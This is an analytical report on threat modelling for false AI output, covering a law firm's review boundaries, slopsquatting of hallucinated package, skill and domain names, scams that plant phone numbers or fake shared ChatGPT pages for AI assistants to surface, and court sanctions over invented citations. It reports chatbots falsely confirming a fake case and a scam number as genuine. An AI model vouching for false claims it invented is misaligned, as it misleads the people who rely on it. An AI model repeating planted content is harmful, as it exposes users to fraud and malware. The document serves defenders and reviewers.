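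The third source is an outsider who influences what the model reads. The relevant MITRE entry is AML.T0067, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, in which an attacker uses prompts to change parts of a response, such as links, recommended next steps or citations, so that it looks trustworthy. The *Citations* sub-technique, AML.T0067.000, has three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to material that the attacker supplied. The last is the most troublesome for a law firm, because an associate could open the source, find the exact sentence that the assistant quoted, and still be wrong to rely on it.

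Outsiders can attack whenever the firm loads an opponent's documents into the assistant, even if the text contains no hidden instructions. Another entry, AML.T0066, covers content written to be retrieved by the system and influence the user, which MITRE says "abuses the trust the user has in the system". A false statement in an ordinary-looking memo would fit. An opponent who planted one would risk sanctions, so the firm could reasonably rate this as unlikely, but the author of a misleading web page risks much less.

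MITRE grades all of these entries "Demonstrated", which falls between "Feasible" and "Realized". That grade is reason enough to include them in a threat model, though it doesn't measure how often the attacks happen. Researchers have documented some of them in detail, particularly those that use invented software packages.

Standard threat modelling tools can lead a team to overlook the first source, ordinary error. Ditz and colleagues look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack, and a model that invents a case without anyone's help doesn't fit neatly under any of them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against "exaggerating attention on adversaries", and Microsoft tells teams to include accidents and overreliance. For most law firms, ordinary error will probably be the most common source by far.

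### The table

The firm can now fill in one row for each boundary.

| Boundary | Possible false output | Who benefits | Current check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside documents to assistant | A planted statement, which the assistant repeats with a correct citation | The opponent, or the author of a web page | None | The firm builds its argument on a false fact |
| Assistant to associate's draft | An invented case, or a real one that doesn't support the point | Nobody at first, then the opponent who finds it | The associate looks up citations if there is time, and keeps no record | The error now looks like the associate's own research |
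| Draft to partner | The same errors, with a summary that repeats them | The same opponent | The partner reads the draft and the assistant's summary; catch rate unknown | The error gains the partner's authority |
| Approved brief to court | Any error that the partner missed | The same opponent | Local counsel signs, often on the day of the deadline | Sanctions, a corrected filing and damage to the client's case |
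| Assistant's answer to client | A wrong deadline, or an invented web address that an outsider now owns | The client's opponent, or the owner of the address | The associate's own reading | The client loses the right to appeal, or pays a stranger |

Whoever benefits from an accidental error has a reason to look for it, and in litigation that is usually the other side. When the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing AI-invented material in 2026, opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed it.

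The firm still shouldn't list "opposing counsel" as a check, because the brief has already crossed the last boundary by the time opposing counsel sees it. Some opponents also can't check the brief because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who represent themselves have no access to commercial legal databases. They add that courts agree that opposing lawyers, clerks and judges are badly placed to do the checking that the filer skipped.

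The usual way to decide which row to deal with first is to multiply impact by likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for AI systems that operate at massive scale, where a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day. It ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood only to choose the kind of response. A firm of 60 lawyers doesn't work at that scale, so it can give likelihood more weight than Microsoft does for ordinary errors. For deliberate attacks, a history of few incidents is poor evidence that few will follow.

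Either way, the client emails should probably come first in the table, even though the firm's policy left them out. The firm can correct a brief, but a client who has missed an appeal deadline may have no remedy. The only person checking those emails is the associate who already believed the answer.

### "Human review" with no evidence behind it

The column for current checks is the easiest to fill in badly. A team writes "human review", and the row looks finished because a human does review the brief.

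Sullivan & Cromwell could have listed several safeguards against overtrust in a threat model. On 18 April 2026 it still had to apologize to a New York bankruptcy judge for errors in an emergency motion, some of them AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified completion. The training "repeatedly emphasizes the risk" of hallucinations, according to the firm's letter, quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm also had an AI policy and a process for reviewing citations. But nobody followed the policy when preparing the motion, and the review missed the false citations, as the firm admits in the letter, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell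 apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

NIST's glossary entry for *security control assessment* covers whether an organization has implemented a control correctly, whether the control operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. According to the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell implemented its training correctly. In this case, however, its policy did not operate as intended, and its citation review did not produce the desired outcome. A threat model that recorded only whether each control existed would have shown no weakness in any of the three the day before the filing.

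One failure doesn't prove that the review was useless, since it may have caught many earlier errors. To judge how well the review works, a firm would need to know the share of errors it catches, which can't be determined from an apology letter.

A steady stream of approvals does not show that a review works, either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more work than they can handle, they keep approving at the same pace, either in batches with little examination or on the strength of the submitter's reputation. A partner who now gets ten briefs a week instead of four, because the assistant has made drafting faster, may do both. Each brief may also take more work to review. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each legal document and draw on less familiar cases, which are harder to verify.

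A more useful entry would give the reviewer's role, what material they see, how long the review takes, whether they can delay the filing, and the date and result of the last test, which for most firms would be "never tested".

### Reviewers who see only the AI's account

Tracing the diagram's arrows back from the partner in the example reveals a further problem. Both the draft and the case summary originate with the assistant, though the draft reaches her through the associate. If the assistant has misread a case, its summary may well repeat the draft's mistake, and the partner will find that the two documents agree.

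*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters what material reviewers use to check an AI's answers. Participants judged whether answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three conservation articles were correct. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong on average. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against three passages that a search program had picked, and a third against a language model's explanation.

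Both the passages and the model's explanations made people faster. People with the passages judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more of the answers and caught fewer of the errors, even though some of the explanations included a statement that the answer was wrong.

The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and one told to look for faults might have helped more. The participants also lacked the expertise in the subject that a partner would have in hers. Still, an assistant that summarizes the cases it has chosen to cite is doing much the same thing as a model justifying its own answer.

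A longer account from the AI is not necessarily better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Although the display listed the agent's steps, with summaries in between, people still missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

The firm could fix its diagram by adding an arrow directly from the case database to the partner. The easiest way to do this would be to show the partner retrieved passages. In the Irons experiment, though, the search program picked passages partly by matching the words of the AI's answer, so it could miss a paragraph that contradicted the answer in different words. For the few cases that an argument depends on, the partner needs the full judgments and enough time to read them.

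## Checking how attackers exploit errors that users believe

The law firm's table includes two ways for an outsider to profit: registering a web address that the assistant invents, and planting a statement for it to repeat. The table doesn't show whether criminals use either method. Criminals have taken money and passwords from people who trusted a phone number in an AI answer or a chat page on ChatGPT's own website. They have had much less visible success with names that models invent, although researchers have studied those more closely.

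### Why a repeated error is worth owning

An attacker can do little with a hallucination unless the model repeats it. Suppose 10,000 developers ask a model the same question over a year, and 500 of them get the name of a software package that doesn't exist. If the model makes up a new name each time, an attacker who registers one will reach at most one developer. If 250 developers get the same name, registering it reaches all 250. The error rate is 5% in both cases, so a team that tracks only that rate would miss the difference.

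Models repeat some of the package names they invent. Kaspersky's *How AI creates “slopsquatting” supply-chain risks* describes a study at the 2025 USENIX Security conference in which researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten times. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that 43% of the invented names came back on every run and 58% came back more than once. Because the researchers chose prompts that had already produced invented names, these percentages don't show how often a new prompt would produce one.

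Repetition also lets an attacker exploit many invented recommendations by claiming only a few names. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied how models recommend agent skills, which are instruction files that an AI agent loads for a particular task. The models repeated some invented names in up to 7.8 out of ten runs, and in one experiment the 500 most frequent names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations. The researchers then published a harmless skill under one of the invented names, and the coding agent Claude Code recommended it, as they had predicted.

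A high error rate doesn't guarantee this kind of concentration. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested whether six models knew the online locations of software projects. The models were wrong 92.4% of the time about projects published in 2025, compared with 0.9% for projects from before 2019. A model can't have learned about a project that appeared after its training ended, and new projects are the ones people most need to ask about. But the wrong answers varied a good deal. The most common wrong answer for a project made up only 9% to 35% of that project's wrong answers.

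The attacker also needs a false name that they can register. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to the two main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Until someone registers an invented package name, a developer who tries to install it only gets an error. After that, a developer who follows the same answer from the model installs whatever code that person uploaded.

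### Invented packages

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that AI models invent, so that people who trust the models install it. The USENIX study, by Spracklen and colleagues, is the usual source for how often models invent such names. It covered 576,000 code samples written by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

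These figures are now out of date, though people still quote them as current. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, August 2026) took its headline from the study's overall rate of 19.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides a newer figure. Churilov gave the same prompts to five frontier models (those near the top of the field) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 responses. For the November 2026 version of the paper, Churilov checked every suspect name against the live registries by two methods, on two days, and removed names that turned out to be correct code.

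The five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, which is a big change from 2024. However, the lowest rate in 2026 was 3.63%, almost the same as the lowest rate in the USENIX study, 3.59%.

The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than this. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make those models look better than they are. But Churilov did not test agents that can look up a name before suggesting it, which might remove many of the errors.

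All five models had 104 invented package names in common. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names in Churilov's data but 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Outsiders can't register every one of the 104, because an organization controls the family of names that four of them belong to, and the registries' rules block others. Churilov gives no current count of how many of the 88 Python names are available to register.

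An early version of Churilov's list of shared names was online by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. Over roughly those six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1%. The rate was about the same for names on the public list (1 of 104) as for names that Churilov had never published (24 of 2,178). This is only weak evidence that publishing such names is safe, because the experiment was too small to detect an increase unless the rate rose to about one name in ten, and people downloaded the archived copy of the list only 20 times.

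One of the 25 packages contained malware, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some of their owners may be researchers or defenders. So attackers published malware under at least one and at most 23 of the 2,282 names in six months.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed, which shows that criminals and models can come up with the same names. Churilov calls such names natural targets, although npm now holds 13 of them with placeholder packages. The security company Socket judged a placeholder of this kind unexploitable when it reviewed Churilov's earlier list.

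### A false name that spread by copying

A made-up package name can also repeat because people copy it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding instructions across the code-sharing site GitHub for installing react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to one upload on 17 October 2025 that contained 47 AI-written skill files, which apparently no human had reviewed.

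Other people copied the files. About 100 of the copies were exact, one user put the instructions into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated them into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the package name so that an attacker couldn't, it appeared in 237 repositories (project folders). The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to automated mirrors and security scanners. It was downloaded 12 more times over the next five days.

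Eriksen attributes those 12 to AI agents following the skill files. That is likely, since unused packages normally get no downloads after the first day, but a download counter doesn't identify who is downloading. Nobody was harmed. The 237 repositories are also less alarming than they sound, because people copied a single mistake into them, and most are obscure projects. The copying is still worrying for defenders, because it spread an error that a model had made once without any model needing to make it again.

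A 2024 demonstration reached many more people. Durnas describes in *What is Slopsquatting?* how Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed models inventing a Python package called huggingface-cli and uploaded an empty package under that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had pasted the command to install it into the public instructions for one of its projects.

### Malware with names a model might invent

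Real malware has appeared under names of this sort, but nobody has shown that AI advice led victims to it. In October 2025 Koi Security reported finding 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total, and named the campaign PhantomRaven. One package was called unused-imports, while the genuine tool is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi says that victims installed such packages because AI tools recommended them. Its evidence is that other packages listed the malware among their components, which shows that somebody trusted the name but doesn't show where they got it. A hurried developer could have shortened the genuine name without asking a model.

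The download total doesn't show how many downloads came from AI advice either. If each package drew the 60 to 100 automated downloads that Eriksen considers normal on a first day, scanners and mirrors would account for at most 12,600 of the 86,000. The rest could include downloads by people following AI advice or old web pages, and by build systems that reinstall the same package every night.

Durnas, who like Eriksen works for the security company Aikido, is franker about this than most vendors: "we can’t prove what the attackers intend with the names". The same caution should apply to later waves. Endor Labs found another 88 PhantomRaven packages, according to VPN Central's *New PhantomRaven npm wave uses 88 malicious packages to steal developer secrets*. In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, which Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants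 exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, linked to AI hallucinations. The names are plausible, but a plausible name can fool people even if no AI model has suggested it.

The closest case to a complete attack is one that Churchill reports second-hand from the software firm Softjourn. An AI coding agent recommended a package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. The firm requires staff to check any package an AI suggests, so the engineer looked at the project's page, saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

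### Invented web addresses

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, applied the same idea to web addresses in 2026. It ran 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands through two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million addresses. From these it drew up a watch list of about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered. (A domain is the part of an address that someone can buy, such as example.com.)

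Unit 42's own breakdown is hard to reconcile with that total. Unit 42 reports that only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,630, had an unregistered domain, and that the rest were made-up pages or sections on domains that exist. Since 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains, I would treat the larger number as an upper limit.

Unit 42 also wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. One asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal company's online marketplace. Such prompts can greatly raise the failure rate. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small model that runs on a developer's own computer, giving it a second try whenever it named a suspicious package. It named one on both tries for 0% to 10% of routine coding requests, but for 40% to 73% of requests designed to provoke the error. Unit 42's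 rates are therefore a poor guide to what a customer asking ordinary questions would get from a leading assistant.

Unit 42's most striking result is that attackers registered some of the domains 18 to 51 days after the models in its study had invented them. On 8 March 2026, for example, the models produced addresses at a domain resembling a national postal service's marketplace. Someone registered the domain on 31 March and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole card details. The attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 concludes that the attacker's name for the site, like its own, came from a model's predictions. However, the evidence shows only that the assistant helped with the code, not whether it chose the name.

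Some of these matches could be coincidences. Fraudsters were adding words like "login" and "business" to brand names long before chatbots, so a very long list of such combinations will include a few of the addresses they register. One attacker registered a fake address for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. A fair test would compare the watch list with an equally long list made by simple rules, but Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against malicious addresses, doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't identify anyone who reached a fraudulent site because an AI sent them there.

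Even so, the list could help defenders, because a brand that knows which false addresses are likely can monitor or buy them, whether or not a fraudster would have got the idea from a chatbot.

### Criminals who borrow an assistant's authority

The clearest victims trusted a shared AI conversation rather than an invented name. ChatGPT and Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page at the assistant's own address. In December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated a malware infection on a Mac and found that it began with a Google search for how to clear disk space. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* recounts that the user opened a shared ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results and ran the command it recommended. An attacker had created the conversation, and the command installed a program that stole the user's password and kept collecting data.

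Others found the same trick soon afterwards. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) repeated the search and found a malicious ChatGPT page at the top of Google's sponsored results. Kaspersky uncovered a separate campaign in which attackers bought search advertisements for a shared chat disguised as an installation guide, according to Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025).

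In these cases, the victim trusted the attacker's text because it was on chatgpt.com and looked like any other ChatGPT answer. A more accurate model would not have helped, because the text was not an accidental model error and someone who asked ChatGPT the question directly would not have seen the attacker's page.

Fraud with false customer-service numbers comes closer to ordinary overtrust. Scammers post a number they control on review sites and forums, and an AI search tool repeats it as the company's own. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the case of Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas businessman who wanted to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. Rivlin called a number that, by his account, Google's AI Overview had highlighted, and agreed to pay $768. Two more charges appeared on his card the next day. He cancelled the card, and the charges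 were later refunded. The Post's columnist found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines.

In 2024, an earlier victim did try to check a suspicious number for Facebook support that he had found in a Google search, by asking Meta's own AI chatbot whether it was genuine (Willison, 2024). The check failed because the chatbot hallucinated that the number was genuine and that Meta listed it, and the man fell for the scam.

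*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a newer method, in which scammers break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and leave documents full of false phone numbers there. Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, regularly deals with travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number that Google showed them. The article's main example is weaker evidence, because American Express blocked the $4,500 charge that a traveller approved after calling a false airline number, and it isn't clear whether the number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

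Security researchers in Israel found scammers planting false phone numbers for 374 brands, including airlines and banks, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Google told them that such reports were "out of scope" for its reward programme, consistent with its published exclusions. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is a poor reason to dismiss a scam, because a false number that appears in only a few answers can still reach many callers.

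### How often this happens

Nobody has a good count of victims, and the available numbers mostly measure exposure. For example, the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site warned the shopper away from it. The number of real shoppers who would have paid is unknown, and some questions, such as those about a brand's regional websites, were more likely than others to bring up risky sites.

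Figures for malware can mislead in the same way. The program in the Huntress case, AMOS, accounted for almost 40% of the Mac protection updates that Sophos issued in 2025, according to the company's *Why AMOS matters*. But criminals also spread AMOS through fake installers and pirated software, and Sophos doesn't say what share arrived through AI chats.

Slopsquatting may have had victims even though none have been confirmed. Someone who has called a false phone number usually remembers where they found it, and may complain to a bank or a newspaper. But a developer's computer may record which package it installed without recording that a chatbot suggested it, so an investigator could easily miss the connection.

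Registrations don't have this problem, because a registry shows that a name has an owner whether or not anybody has noticed a victim. That makes Churilov's 1% in six months the best evidence that attackers have not rushed to claim invented names. Cost can't be what holds them back, since uploads are free and Churilov spent only about $1,160 running the models. I suspect most criminals have easier methods. Scammers were already planting phone numbers and had call centres in place before AI answers gave them another place to put the numbers.

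This could change quickly, because one well-publicized success is enough to attract imitators to a cheap attack. For now, a security team could reasonably treat false contact details and doctored chat pages as current threats, and invented packages and web addresses as rare but worth watching. The law firm should also amend the row for client emails in its table. That row lists an invented web address that an outsider now owns, but a client is probably more likely to end up paying a stranger because of a false phone number for a court office or a bank.

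## Learning from invented citations in court filings

Court orders are an unusually good record of how lawyers fail to catch false AI output despite their duty to check it. Unlike most people who act on a false AI answer, lawyers who cite an invented case often have to explain how it happened, because a judge can question them under oath and publish their answers.

### The missed checks in Mata v. Avianca

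Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and ChatGPT made some up. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records what happened next in enough detail to show five checks that could have stopped the invented decisions.

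Schwartz looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He cited it anyway, because he assumed that ChatGPT could not produce a case that didn't exist. (His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one.)

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but did not look up any of the cases it cited, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research.

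Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

The court then ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written and took them to LoDuca, who signed another sworn statement. A careful reader would have noticed that the *Varghese* excerpt starts with a claim over one man's death and continues with a different man whom an airline had refused to let board. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish".

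Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT said that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw. A partner who checks a draft against the same assistant's summary makes a similar mistake.

Schwartz, Avianca and the court each searched for the case and found nothing, because it didn't exist. The firm failed because it had no rule for what to do when a search found nothing, so the decision fell to Schwartz, who couldn't imagine that the case was fake. A rule requiring lawyers to remove any citation they can't find from the brief would have worked even though Schwartz suspected nothing.

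Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He said the record "now would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March. False cases are also easy to pass on by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm included three of the invented cases in their own brief's list of authorities, then noticed and removed them.

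### Four lawyers and six invented cases in Mississippi

By 2026 few lawyers could plausibly claim not to have heard of the problem. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city over legal fees. On each side, a lead lawyer from another state wrote the briefs, which also carried the signature of a Mississippi lawyer acting as local counsel. According to the June 2026 *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the city's briefs cited four nonexistent cases and Withers's brief cited two.

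The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research software. She had attended courses that covered AI, but she skipped the verification, and she first said that the software wasn't built to cover Mississippi. Withers's lead lawyer worked alone, had no such policy, and had used an AI drafting program for months. She told the court that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her.

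Neither local counsel knew that the lead lawyers were using AI. One discussed the drafts with her colleague but never looked at the citations. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read, and he did not see these filings before they were submitted. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp".

In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers pointed out the false citations. In Mississippi, all four lawyers learned of the false citations in their own briefs from the court, so apparently each side either didn't look up the other's cases or didn't report what it found. A threat model that counted the local signature and the opponent as two further checks would have been wrong about both. Lawyers who don't verify their own citations are probably less likely to verify anyone else's, so these failures tend to occur together.

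People sometimes rely on checks that don't exist. State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that invented authorities appeared in eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer responsible had wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations.

In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI answer during an internet search. The invented West Ham match entered the Birmingham police report in much the same way.

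### Real cases that don't support the claim

The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that exposes invented cases by matching citations against more than 18 million on its site. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists three problems the service can't detect: a real case that doesn't support the point, a real case that a later court has overturned, and an argument that concedes something the client needed. A commercial citator, a service that tracks later rulings on each case, can flag an overturned decision. The other two problems require a human reader, who must also know the client's position to recognize a harmful concession.

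Misdescribed cases may be becoming more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. The brief in *Mata* also misdescribed cases. Besides the invented cases, it cited some real ones, and only two of those supported its claims.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, shows that a correction can leave errors in place. A lawyer's brief attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned of this, he filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases decided, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did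 not penalize the firm.

In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had been cited to support. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In Mississippi, the city's lead lawyer argued that her legal statements were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck".

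Courts can be more lenient about errors involving real cases than about invented ones. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that declined to sanction a lawyer for sloppy citations, including false quotations, over a dissent that wanted the same penalties as for AI hallucinations. Yet errors about real cases are more dangerous to clients, because a real case cited for a false statement of law can mislead the judge, while an invented case cited for a true statement wastes everyone's time and embarrasses the lawyer.

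### Tools made for lawyers

Paid specialist tools that retrieve real cases before answering can still hallucinate. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading products of this type and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in a study published in 2025, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates apply to the tools' answers, so they don't show how often a false claim ends up in a brief. They are also probably out of date, because the products have changed since.

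Newer models make mistakes that are harder to see. In 2026, Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, tested models on writing whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Checking only whether each cited case existed would have missed all of these mistakes.

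Vendors' promises have added to the overtrust. In 2025 a California lawyer who had cited one invented case and misdescribed two others pointed out that LexisNexis advertised its tool as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) recounts that the researcher Damien Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. In April 2026, in a case where a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool.

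We can't tell from court records which AI tool is safest. Vaquill reviewed the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database of cases with invented citations and found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT also has far more users, so its higher count is weak evidence that it is less safe.

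### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The best available breakdown by filer is slightly older. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October, when there were 2,184 entries in total, and counted 1,492 from the United States. Of the US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Across all countries, more than 800 decisions involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

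The database doesn't divide as neatly by kind of falsehood, because one filing often contains several kinds. Charlotin labels each entry in *AI Hallucination Cases* with what the court found, such as fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Any total by kind would also depend on how thoroughly each judge checked the filing. A judge who finds that one cited case doesn't exist may see no need to check whether the filing describes the real ones accurately.

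Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, and he says he does not track all false citations. No entry appears if a case settles before anyone reads the brief, or if a judge ignores a doubtful citation and rules on other grounds. Citations that misdescribe a case must be especially likely to go unrecorded. The 2,334 cases can also include decisions in which the court only warned the filer, so the total is not a count of punishments.

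The database also doesn't give a rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI. A Stanford CIS analysis found that 90% of the firms in 114 American cases were solo practices or small firms. That could mean small firms check less, file more of the briefs in the courts where these cases arise, or are less likely than large firms to find and correct errors before a judge finds them. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

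Other trackers have the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes both confirmed and suspected cases among its 100. Law360 Canada found that Canadian courts and tribunals identified 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. Only seven of those decisions dated from 2024.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. But some of the fall is probably due to cases being added to the database late. The 2026 figures total 1,390, so if they cover the whole database, about 944 of its 2,334 entries date from before 2026. Yet eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) found only 690 cases listed on 16 December 2025. Even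 at six new cases a day, the rest of December would explain only about 90 of the 254 additional cases.

Charlotin therefore seems to have added at least 160 older cases afterwards, about a fifth of what the database would have held at the end of the year. A similar proportion of late additions would raise the count for the third quarter of 2026 from 376 to about 450, close to the first quarter's. Late additions are less likely to explain the larger drop in the fourth quarter, though those cases have had the least time to reach the list.

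Decisions also lag behind filings. The false citations in Mississippi were filed in November 2025, and the sanctions order came seven months later. A drop in decisions this autumn would partly reflect what lawyers and models were doing in the spring.

### Whether sanctions deter

Most recorded penalties are modest. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers that Vaquill examined, 158 include a sum of money. The median is $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*, and the largest is $110,204, in *Couvrette*. These sums include payments towards the other side's legal fees. Only 116 entries, about one in five, record a professional sanction.

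Some 2026 orders went beyond fines. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practice before it for six months. In Mississippi, Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two lead lawyers from her district for two years. She had already cancelled the trial, and both clients had to find new lawyers, though Withers could represent himself instead. The Delaware court that spared a last-minute local counsel treated a similar lapse much more leniently, so a lawyer can't easily predict the penalty.

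Several lawyers repeated the error after a judge confronted them. Withers's lead lawyer apologized to Aycock in January 2026, then filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised that it wouldn't happen again and then, as a judge there put it, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Masnick describes a corrected brief in June 2026 that contained more fake cases. These examples show that a sanction can fail, but not how often, because the record doesn't show when a lawyer learns to check.

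The totals look worse for deterrence. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by 12 October 2026, a pace of about 460 a year. But fast enough growth in AI use would raise the number even if every lawyer became more careful. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain a doubling in the yearly pace of entries by itself, but the survey figures don't show how much more each associate used AI, and summer associates may not resemble the lawyers who sign briefs.

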